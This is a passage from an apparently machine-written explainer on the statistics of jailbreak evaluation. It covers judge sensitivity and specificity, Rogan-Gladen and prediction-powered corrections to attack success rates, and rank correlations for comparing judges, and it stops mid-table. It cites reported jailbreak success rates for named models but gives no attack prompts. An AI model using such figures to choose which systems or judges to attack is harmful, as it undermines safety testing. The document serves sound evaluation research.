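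A mismatch also matters less when testers know which attack it favors. Extra attempts can never lower an ASR at K, so an attack that has the higher ASR with fewer attempts would also have the higher ASR with equal attempts, provided the requests, system and judge are the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, He and colleagues found that a single fixed template succeeded on 62% of requests with one call, while two other attacks still had lower success rates after ten calls.

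Comparisons between papers need a wider margin of error than their confidence intervals give. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) used a coding agent to re-implement 30 published attacks and compared the new ASRs with the published ones. The average difference was 0.26 points, but individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above, and the mean absolute gap was 5.7 points. A five-point difference between two papers could therefore come from the implementation alone.

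Claims about a single system don't need a matching study. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) accepts the criticisms of ASR comparisons but denies that they make safety benchmarks close to worthless. Suppose a system gives no harmful answers to 520 requests. If the trials are roughly independent, this result is about 14 times as probable if the true rate is 0.5% as it is if the true rate is 1%. That is useful evidence about the system under that attack and judge, but weak evidence of how well the system would withstand a different attack.

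Detailed records would make more comparisons possible later. If testers save every response in order, another team can apply its own judge or calculate the ASR for fewer attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough. If testers stopped at the first success and a stricter judge later rejects that response, even complete logs can't show whether one of the remaining attempts would have succeeded.

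## How do the judge's mistakes change the rate, and can they be corrected?

Write θ for the true ASR, Se for the judge's sensitivity and Sp for its specificity. A harmful response counts as a success with probability Se, and a harmless one with probability 1 − Sp, so the judge reports on average

$$R=\theta\,Se+(1-\theta)(1-Sp).$$

The second term matters most at low rates, because nearly all responses are harmless. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports a true rate of 4% as 8.4%. Real successes contribute 3.6 points and false positives 4.8, so more than half of the reported successes are harmless responses. At a true rate of 80%, the same judge reports 73%, because missed successes outnumber false positives. The two kinds of mistake cancel when θ equals (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 33% for this judge.

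The formula is equivalent to R = (1 − Sp) + Jθ, where J = Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to harm. If a judge has the same error rates on two systems, the 1 − Sp term cancels when we subtract one rate from the other, and the reported gap is J times the true gap. With J = 0.85, a fall from 10% to 5% looks like a fall of 4.25 points, but the systems are still ranked correctly.

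The judge can reverse the ranking of two systems if its error rates differ between them. Suppose the systems have true attack success rates of 5% and 3%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from both. If it wrongly flags 2% of the first system's harmless responses and 6% of the second's, the measured rates are 6.4% and 8.5%. The safer system looks worse, and a larger test would make the testers more confident in the wrong ranking.

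### How often judges are wrong

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public test set for attacks. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small open-weight language models with a short rubric. The paper gives precision (the share of reported successes that are truly harmful) and recall (another name for sensitivity). Its figures imply that 270 of the responses, or 45%, were harmful, and the other columns follow from that:

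| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 99% | 3% |

Gao did not tune the rubric or test any large commercial model, so the bottom rows are a reason for caution about judges set up this way, not about language models in general. The classifier also had an advantage because the dataset was built to validate it.

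A more recent judge makes fewer false positives but still misses many jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its evaluator on 600 human-labelled examples and found that it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber, so its overall sensitivity depends on the mix of topics. Its false-positive rate was 4.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% on every other model.

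The differences between systems can be much larger. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, scored five systems with two recent safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. On two of the systems the classifiers differed by about 30 points:

| System | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 42.9% |
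| DeepSeek-7B | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 54.7% | 58.6% |

Qwen3-8B is the most vulnerable of the five according to one classifier and the least vulnerable according to the other.

Song and colleagues also had people check two other judges. Llama Guard's false-positive rate was 60% on DeepSeek-7B and 0% on GPT-4.1-mini. The published agreement figures imply 9 mistakes in only 15 harmless responses and none in 11, so the 60% has a Wilson interval of 36% to 80%. Fisher's test still gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the difference between the two rates. The second judge is a GPT model, which the paper names differently in its text and in a caption. Its sensitivity, calculated in the same way from the agreement figures, was about 4% on DeepSeek-7B and 89% on Gemini.

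Judges' error rates are hard to compare across papers because researchers usually validate their chosen judge on their own data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* runs six evaluators on the same two human-labelled datasets, so their error rates can be compared.

### When a judge disagrees with itself

A language model judge that samples its answers may label the same response differently on a second reading. To measure this, testers save the responses and run the judge on each of them m times. If a response gets s success labels, the share of pairs of labels that disagree is

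$$\frac{2s(m-s)}{m(m-1)},$$

and the average over all responses is the judge's self-disagreement rate. Four success labels and one failure give 0.4. If 90 responses in 100 get unanimous labels and the other 10 split four to one, the rate is 4%. Arawjo's evalstats package reports a similar quantity for repeated runs, the variance of the scores on each item.

Self-disagreement adds noise to the ASR. If D is the self-disagreement rate and n the number of responses, repeated scoring of the same responses gives ASRs with a standard deviation of √(D/(2n)), which is 0.4 points for D = 4% and n = 1,000. This noise is small, but a rule that combines several labels can turn self-disagreement into a large shift in the ASR. A response that the judge labels harmful 90% of the time gets ten harmful labels in a row only 35% of the time. This explains why the ASRs of Monteuuis and colleagues fell so far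 when an attack counted as successful only if the judge labeled the response harmful in all ten calls.

A judge that gives a response the same label on every run can still be wrong. Setting its temperature to zero removes the noise but not the errors, and a majority vote over several runs picks the more common label, whether or not it is right. Sensitivity and specificity already include the effect of the judge's inconsistency, as long as testers measure them with the same procedure they use for the ASR. For example, if the ASR uses a majority of five labels, the calibration should too.

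### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the first formula for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+\widehat{Sp}-1}{\widehat{Se}+\widehat{Sp}-1},$$

where p̂ is the reported rate. Testers estimate Se and Sp from a calibration set, a group of responses with labels from both people and the judge. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by J.

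Suppose a calibration set contains 70 harmful and 94 harmless responses, and the judge correctly labels 61 of the harmful ones and 91 of the harmless ones. Sensitivity is 87.1%, specificity is 96.8% and J is 0.84. If the judge then labels 100 of 1,000 test responses harmful, the corrected rate is (0.100 − 0.032)/0.84, or 8.1%.

If the testers treat the two error rates as exactly known, the interval around 8.1% is about ±2.2 points. That is too narrow, because 3 mistakes in 94 could easily have been 1 or 6. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an interval that includes this uncertainty. The variance behind it is

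$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right],$$

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues also add a success and a failure to each calibration count and about 1.92 of each to the test results, much as Agresti and Coull did, and shift the centre slightly. In the example their interval runs from 2.0% to 12.2%.

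About 78% of the variance comes from the 94 harmless calibration responses and 20% from the 1,000 test responses, so even an unlimited number of test responses would narrow the interval only from ±5.1 to ±4.6 points. The 70 harmful calibration responses contribute 2%, because their term contains θ², which is tiny at low rates. For the same reason, having few successes in the calibration set matters less when the true rate is low. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), people found only 48 successes among 1,040 responses to one attack. A judge that caught 40 of the 48 would have a sensitivity between 70% and 91%, but at a true rate near 5% this uncertainty hardly affects the corrected ASR.

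Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels. The ordinary interval around the reported rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the few values where the judge's mistakes cancel. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time throughout.

Gao recommends a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision depends on how common harmful responses are. If the true rate were 5%, the same classifier would report 20%, and multiplying by the same precision would give 17%, while Rogan-Gladen would give 5%. Gao acknowledges that the simpler correction doesn't account for successful attacks that the judge misses.

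### Corrected rates below zero

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative rate whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, which is 3.2% with the calibration set above. Testers can set negative results to zero, but this doesn't make them more informative.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measures how often language models recommend films that a catalogue does not contain. The judge reported rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% for four models, and correcting for the judge's mistakes pushed three of them below zero. Ravikumar attributes this to the calibration set, which had only three missing films. The figures suggest that the judge's false positives were the cause. It apparently marked one of about 40 films that were in the catalogue as missing, an error rate of 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four reported rates.

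When the attack success rate (ASR) is low, an error in the judge's estimated false-positive rate carries over almost in full to the corrected ASR. Getting the corrected ASR to within ±1 point therefore requires knowing the false-positive rate at least that accurately, which takes over 1,100 human-labeled harmless responses if the false-positive rate is 3%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of rare events in police crash records, points out that when only about one case in a thousand is real, false positives outnumber true cases unless specificity is nearly perfect. At 99% specificity, there would be ten false positives for every real case.

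A reported rate of zero is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found about a fifth of the known failure patterns in customer-service agents. It argues that a judged rate of 0% places no limit on the true rate without human data. A limit can be calculated from a trustworthy estimate of the judge's sensitivity. If a judge catches 20% of harmful responses and flags none of 1,000, the upper limit on the reported rate is 0.37%, and dividing by 0.20 gives a limit of 1.8% on the true rate. But if the judge's sensitivity on the system being tested is actually 4%, the limit on the true rate is 9%.

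### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose testers have 2,000 responses and people label 200 of them, chosen at random. The judge labels all 2,000. On the 200, the results are:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Human: harmless | 10 | 173 | 183 |
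| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The judge marks 12.5% of this sample as successful attacks and people mark 8.5%, so the judge's rate is 4 points too high. The judge marks 12.0% of the other 1,800 responses as successful, and subtracting the 4 points gives an estimate of 8.0%.

This is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the random sample shows how far off its rate is on average. A poor judge can make the estimate very noisy, though. An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

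$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\left(\hat p_{\text{rest}}-\hat p_{\text{sample}}\right).$$

Here Ȳ is the human rate on the labelled sample, and the bracket is the judge's rate on the remaining responses minus its rate on the sample. If the judge's rate is lower on the remaining responses, the sample probably contained too many successes, and the estimate should come down. The weight λ scales this correction, with 1 giving plain PPI and 0 leaving out the judge's scores.

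Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the best weight is

$$\lambda=\frac{n}{n+m}\,(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

where m and n are the numbers of responses with and without human labels, μ₁ is the share of the judge's successes that are truly harmful, and μ₀ is the share of its failures that are. In the example, λ is 0.9 × (15/25 − 2/175), or 0.53. The estimate is 8.5% minus 0.53 times half a point, which is 8.2%.

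| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | 0.8 |
| 200 human labels alone | 8.5% | 2.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 7.9% | 2.2 |
| PPI | 8.0% | 1.9 |
| PPI++ | 8.2% | 1.5 |

PPI++ is as precise here as about 356 human labels would be on their own. Rogan-Gladen does slightly worse than ignoring the judge.

That result is typical at low rates. Lee and colleagues compare the Rogan-Gladen correction with an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. They find that even with unlimited judge labels, the correction is more precise only when θ is close enough to 50%. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, θ must be between 17% and 83%. If both are below about 85%, human labels alone are always at least as precise.

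Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method has a smaller variance than well-tuned PPI++ on binary labels. They also simulated 2,000 responses with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With only 20 labels, Rogan-Gladen was noticeably biased.

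On real data, the judge may add very little. Chen and colleagues took human votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and used 10% of them as labels. Their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The textbook interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, narrower than all three. The judges predicted the votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Lee and colleagues used votes from the same platform and found that none of their seven judges improved on human labels alone.

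### Tests that allow for the judge

A significance test on raw judge labels can be badly wrong even with a decent judge. Suppose two systems both have a true ASR of 5%, and the judge's false-positive rate is 2% on one and 6% on the other, as in the earlier example. The measured ASRs are then 6.4% and 10.2%. With 1,000 requests per system, the ordinary test for two proportions finds a significant difference about 87% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

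PPI can also correct the test. For each request, testers subtract the judge's label for system B from its label for system A, then average these differences. People label both responses for a random sample of requests, which shows how far the judge's average difference is from the human one. Subtracting that bias from the judge's average difference and dividing by the standard error of the result gives the test statistic. Because people label responses from both systems, the correction works even if the judge's error rates differ between them.

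Arawjo implemented nine tests based on this principle, including versions of the Wilcoxon and Mann-Whitney tests for ranked data, and warns against ever testing raw judge scores, even from a judge that agrees well with people. With few labels, the estimated λ is unreliable, so evalstats shrinks it towards a more stable target and includes the uncertainty in λ in the result.

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and human scores, is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. When there are many unlabelled responses, PPI++ reduces the variance of the estimate from human labels by a fraction of about ρ². A ρ² of 0.4 therefore has the same effect as adding about two thirds more human labels, and a ρ² of 0.2 the same effect as adding about a quarter more. The same judge can meet the 0.4 threshold at one ASR and miss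 it at another. For example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a ρ² of 0.73 when the true ASR is 40%, but only 0.36 when it is 4%.

### Can one calibration serve several systems?

PPI needs human labels for every system it corrects, whereas Rogan-Gladen can in principle reuse one calibration set because it needs only the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when harmful responses are much more common in the calibration set than in the test.

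PPI fails in that situation. On a calibration set in which half the responses are harmful, the judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reports a rate of 47.5%, so PPI adds 2.5 points to correct it. On a system with a true rate of 4%, the same judge reports 8.4%. PPI raises this to 10.9%, while Rogan-Gladen gives 4%. PPI is therefore the wrong method if the only human labels come from a published benchmark with a different mix of responses.

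Rogan-Gladen's advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on each system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that any difference in those rates biases the comparison, and that the correction multiplies this bias by 1/J. Suppose testers calibrate only on the first of the two systems with true rates of 5% and 3%. The judge's J on that system is 0.88, and the corrected rates are 5.0% and 7.4%. The order is still wrong, and the correction has widened the gap from 2.1 to 2.4 points. With a J of 0.3, the correction would more than triple the bias.

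In Fiedler's simulations, sharing a calibration could make the comparison worse than using the raw labels. The same thing happened with real data, when two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In one biology case, the shared calibration gave a confidently negative difference although the true difference was positive. The problem was smaller in mathematics, where the values of J were closer.

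Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and an interval for the difference, ΔJ. An interval that excludes zero rules out sharing, but one that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe. For low ASRs, comparing the false-positive rates directly is a better check. In the example with the reversed order, J differs by only 0.04 between the systems, which few calibration sets could detect, but the false-positive rate triples. Checking requires labels for each system, so testers lose much of the expected saving in labels, at least until they have established that a judge is stable. The results from *MultiBreak* give little reason to assume that jailbreak judges are stable.

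### Which responses to label, and how many

For PPI, people must label a random sample of the responses under test. Rogan-Gladen can use a non-random sample, as long as its harmful and harmless examples are typical of those in the test. If the calibration set contains mostly blatant cases and the test mostly borderline ones, the judge's estimated error rates will be too low. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so labeling mistakes remain in the corrected rate.

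Testers often label equal numbers of responses that the judge scored as successful and failed attacks, as *AI Security Leaderboard* did for part of its validation set. This finds more harmful responses, but testers must then weight the labels when they calculate the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and people label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. They find 45 harmful responses in the first group and one in the second. The unweighted sensitivity is 45/46, or 98%. But each flagged response in the sample represents 2 responses and each unflagged one represents 18, so the judge caught about 90 harmful responses and missed about 18, which gives a sensitivity of 90/108, or 83%. *Counting the Uncounted* uses weights of this kind.

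Advice varies on how many human labels are needed. The evalstats package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. Fifteen is a bare minimum, because at a true ASR of 4% a random sample of that size contains no harmful response 54% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a pilot of 10 harmful and 10 harmless responses, then adding labels of whichever kind reduces the variance most. If the 164 labels in the calibration set above had covered about 137 harmless and 27 harmful responses, the interval would have narrowed from ±5.1 to ±4.5 points.

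They also say that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide when a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity reports a 30% attack success rate. This looks too optimistic, because their formula gives a width of about 13 points with 100 labels of each kind, and the width falls to 10 only with about 180 of each. The corrected rate in that example is also zero, so the formula cuts off the lower half of the interval.

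If the ASR is very low, people can read every response that the judge flags, which removes the false positives. With 2,000 responses, a true rate of 1%, 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the judge flags about 58, and people would confirm about 18. If they then read a random 300 of the unflagged responses and find no successes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of unflagged responses that are missed successes, or about 19 responses. The rate for these 2,000 responses therefore lies between 0.9% and about 1.9%. This method takes fewer than 360 human labels and makes no assumption about how the judge behaves on other systems.

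## How do rank correlations measure agreement between judges?

Correcting a judge requires human labels. Testers who have none often score the same systems with a second judge and check whether both judges rank the systems in the same order. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are with a single number, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 on average for unrelated ones. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses two rank correlations to compare language model judges with human voters on nine chatbots.

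### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Suppose that judge 1 ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E, from the highest ASR to the lowest, and judge 2 ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Five systems form ten pairs. The judges disagree about which of A and B is more vulnerable, and about D and E, but they agree on the other eight pairs. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs they order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the number of pairs:

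$$\tau=\frac{n_{\text{same}}-n_{\text{diff}}}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{8-2}{10}=0.6.$$

Without ties, (1 − τ)/2 is the share of pairs that the judges order differently, which is 20% here. That share is easier to interpret than tau itself. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), a paper on search engines, uses this conversion to interpret a tau of 0.84 as about 8% of pairs ordered differently.

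Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated on ranks instead of rates. Without ties it depends only on the differences d between each system's two ranks:

| System | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24}=0.8.$$

Tau counts every reversed pair equally, while rho gives more weight to pairs that are further apart in the ranking. If we add up how many places apart judge 1 ranked the two systems in each pair that judge 2 reverses, the sum of d² is twice that total. In the example, both reversed pairs are neighbours, so the sum of d² is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. If judge 2 had instead ranked the systems B, C, A, D, E, it would still have reversed two pairs (A with B and A with C), and tau would still be 0.6. But A and C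 are two places apart, so the sum of d² would rise to 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 and rho would fall to 0.7.

Rho is usually further from zero than tau, so one paper's rho isn't directly comparable with another's tau. For unrelated variables in large samples, rho is about one and a half times tau. This result dates from 1944, and Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) derive it again in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*.

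Both coefficients also depend on the number of systems. Swapping two pairs of neighbours in a ranking of nine systems gives a tau of 0.89 and a rho of 0.97, the values Han and Kim report for their two best judges. The same swaps in a ranking of five systems give a tau of 0.6 and a rho of 0.8. Neither coefficient accounts for the gaps between the rates, so swapping neighbours at 8% and 9% lowers both coefficients as much as swapping neighbours at 8% and 60%.

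### Ties

Two systems tie when a judge gives them the same score. This often happens when several systems have an ASR of 0%, or when the scale has only a few grades. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), for example, uses tau to compare human scores with model scores on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 3.

Suppose that two judges report these rates:

| System | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% |
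| B | 0% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 5% |
| D | 20% | 30% |
| E | 40% | 20% |

They order seven pairs the same way and one, D and E, differently. Judge 1 ties A with B, and judge 2 ties B with C. Three versions of the coefficient share the numerator 7 − 1 = 6 but divide it by different things. Tau-a divides by all ten pairs. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma divides by the eight pairs that neither judge ties. Tau-b lies between them:

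$$\tau_b=\frac{n_{\text{same}}-n_{\text{diff}}}{\sqrt{(N-t_1)(N-t_2)}}=\frac{6}{\sqrt{9\times 9}}=0.67,$$

where N is the number of pairs, and t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of pairs that each judge ties. The versions can differ much more than they do here:

| Case | Tau-a | Tau-b | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two judges above | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Both judges report judge 1's rates | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
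| Judge 1 separates all five systems, judge 2 reports 0% for all but the most vulnerable | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1 |

The second row shows the main defect of tau-a, which can't reach 1 if there are ties, even when the judges agree completely. With three grades, at least about a third of all pairs are tied in a large sample, so tau-a can't exceed about 0.67. Pohle and colleagues analyse counts of two plant species on 100 forest plots, for which tau-a is 0.12, tau-b is 0.20 and gamma is 0.30.

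Pohle and colleagues prefer gamma because it reaches 1 whenever the two orders never conflict. That seems too generous for comparing judges. In the third row, judge 2 can't tell four of the five systems apart, and gamma doesn't reflect that. Tau-b is the better default here, and is the version that much statistical software computes. A paper should name the version it uses and report how many pairs were tied.

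*Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on machine translation, recommends replacing tau with the share of pairs that a metric orders correctly or correctly calls tied. This share is 70% for the first row and 100% for the second. It is still defined when a judge gives every system the same score, whereas tau-b and gamma become zero divided by zero.

For rho, tied systems share the average of the ranks they occupy. In Judge 1's ranking, A and B would both get 1.5, counting from the lowest rate. Ties make the formula with d² inexact, so testers should calculate the ordinary correlation of the ranks instead, which is 0.82 in the example.

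Ties at 0% may disappear with more requests, since a system with no successes in 50 can still have a true rate of several percent.

### Several judges, and the top of the ranking

Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of judges. Add up the ranks that each system receives from m judges, and write R_i for the total of system i and R̄ for the average total. If there are no ties,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

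W ranges from 0, when all the totals are equal, to 1, when all judges agree and the totals are as far apart as possible. Suppose a third judge ranks the five systems A, C, B, D, E. The totals for A to E are then 4, 6, 8, 13 and 14, with an average of 9. The squared deviations from that average add up to 76, so W is 12 × 76/(9 × 120), or 0.84.

The average rho over all pairs of m judges is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.77 here (the mean of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6). Unrelated rankings therefore give a W of about 1/m on average, so a W of 0.5 from two judges means no correlation. W also doesn't show whether one judge disagrees with the rest. With five judges, W is 0.68 both when four rankings are identical and the fifth is unrelated to them, and when every pair of rankings has a rho of 0.6. Publishing the coefficient for each pair of judges distinguishes these cases.

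Sometimes only one end of the ranking matters, for example if a customer wants the most resistant system. Tau can be high even if the judges disagree about the systems at that end. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which discusses language model judges in search evaluation, cites an argument that tau is less informative at the top of a leaderboard. It adds that including more varied systems raises tau. Suppose ten systems fall into a strong group and a weak group of five each. If two judges agree on which systems belong to each group but disagree on the order of half the pairs within each group, tau is 0 within each group and 0.56 over all ten systems.

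A variant called AP correlation, from research on search engines, gives more weight to the top. It goes down the second judge's ranking from the second place on and calculates, for each system, the share of the systems above it that the first judge also ranks above it. It then averages these shares, doubles the average and subtracts 1:

$$\tau_{AP}=\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{c_i}{i-1}-1,$$

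where c_i is the number of systems correctly placed above position i. For B, A, C, E, D the shares are 0, 1, 1 and 3/4, so the coefficient is 0.375, well below the tau of 0.6. If judge 2 had swapped only A and B, it would be 0.5, and if it had swapped only D and E, it would be 0.875. Tau is 0.8 in both cases. AP correlation can change if the two judges trade places, so testers have to decide which one is the reference. They also have to decide which end is the top, because the most vulnerable and the most resistant systems are at opposite ends.

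### Could the agreement be chance?

A permutation test calculates the probability that a ranking unrelated to judge 1's would agree with it at least as well as judge 2's does. Five systems have 5! = 120 possible orders, all equally likely if the rankings are unrelated. One order reverses no pairs, 4 reverse one pair and 9 reverse two, so the probability of reversing at most two pairs is 14/120. Counting equally strong disagreement doubles this to 28/120, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.23. The same test with rho gives 0.13, because only 8 of the 120 orders have a sum of d² of 4 or less.

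Four systems can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even perfect agreement between two judges has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. A two-sided test on four systems can't reach significance at the 5% level.

| Systems | Pairs | Most reversed pairs with p below 0.05 | Smallest significant tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | None possible | None possible |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 0.87 |
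| 8 | 28 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 45 | 11 | 0.51 |

Large-sample approximations are badly wrong when judges rank only a few systems. If two judges' rankings of n systems are unrelated, the variance of tau is close to 4/(9n) for large n. Using that variance for a tau of 0.6 on five systems gives a p-value of 0.04 instead of the exact 0.23. Since a computer can list every order of eight or nine systems almost instantly, and can shuffle larger sets at random, there is no reason to use the approximation for a typical comparison of judges. The permutation test also works with ties if it shuffles the tied ranks as they are.

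An interval for tau is more useful than a test against zero, because a significant result only rejects the hypothesis that the two rankings are unrelated, which few people would believe about two competent judges. With ten systems, a tau of 0.51 is significant even though the judges disagree on the order of 11 of the 45 pairs.

### An interval for tau

The width of the confidence interval for tau depends on which parts of the test could have been different. If the claim is only about the systems tested, the uncertainty comes from the choice of requests. Testers can bootstrap the requests, keeping every system's responses and both judges' labels for a request together, and recalculate tau for each resample. Han and Kim do this with human votes on a fixed set of nine systems and get a median tau of 0.67, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.72.

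If the claim is that the judges would also agree on systems nobody has tested yet, the systems are a sample too. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared three bootstraps, which resample the inputs, the systems or both. They split three datasets of machine-written summaries in half, by system and by document. From one half they calculated a 95% interval for the correlation between an automatic metric and human scores, and then they checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They used the ordinary correlation of the systems' average scores:

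| Resampled | Intervals containing the other half's correlation |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 58% to 70% |
| Systems only | 76% to 81% |
| Both | 82% to 98% |

Deutsch and colleagues take 95% coverage as the ideal and recommend resampling both systems and documents. But the correlation in the other half of the data is itself a noisy estimate, and a correct 95% interval for the true correlation would contain another equally noisy estimate only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, resampling only systems does quite well, and resampling both sometimes gives intervals that are too wide. Resampling only documents still gives intervals that are clearly too narrow, which supports their conclusion that more of the uncertainty comes from the systems than from the documents.

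Adding requests therefore has limited value for a claim about new systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that scoring more summaries narrowed the intervals less when the bootstrap resampled only systems. Intervals that account for new systems can be very wide. With 16 systems, Deutsch and colleagues report a tau between −0.09 and 0.84 for a common metric, which means the metric might misorder anywhere from one pair in twelve to more than half of all pairs.

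Pohle and colleagues give a formula for tau's confidence interval that needs no resampling. It uses a separate tau for each system, which is the share of other systems that both judges place on the same side of it minus the share they place on opposite sides. In large samples, the standard error of the overall tau is about twice the standard deviation of these values, divided by √n, where n is the number of systems. Pohle and colleagues recommend calculating the interval on the scale of Fisher's transformation, arctanh(τ), and converting the limits back, which improves coverage when tau is near −1 or 1. In their simulations with independent observations, coverage was close to the stated level.

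Pohle and colleagues' small samples had 50 observations, but a comparison of judges rarely includes 50 systems. In the example with five systems, the values are 0.5 for A, B, D and E and 1 for C. The standard error is 0.18, and the transformed interval runs from 0.14 to 0.85. This interval is much too narrow, because it excludes zero although the exact p-value is 0.23. An older approximation, which Pohle and colleagues reject as inaccurate, gives −0.54 to 0.96 and is more believable here. Resampling the systems doesn't help, because five draws with replacement include only 3.4 different systems on average. With so few systems, testers can give an interval for those systems alone, and should list the pairs on which the judges disagree.

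### Agreement on labels

Two judges can rank systems identically and still disagree about many responses. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on labels beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the share of responses that both judges label the same. The chance agreement p_e is the share they would label the same if each judge kept its overall rate of harmful labels but assigned them at random. If the judges label shares a and b of the responses harmful, p_e is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

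Suppose two judges each label 200 responses from each of five systems, and judge 2 labels exactly twice as many as harmful:

| System | Harmful, judge 1 | Harmful, judge 2 | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 9 |
| D | 40 | 80 | 16 |
| E | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| Total | 150 | 300 | 55 |

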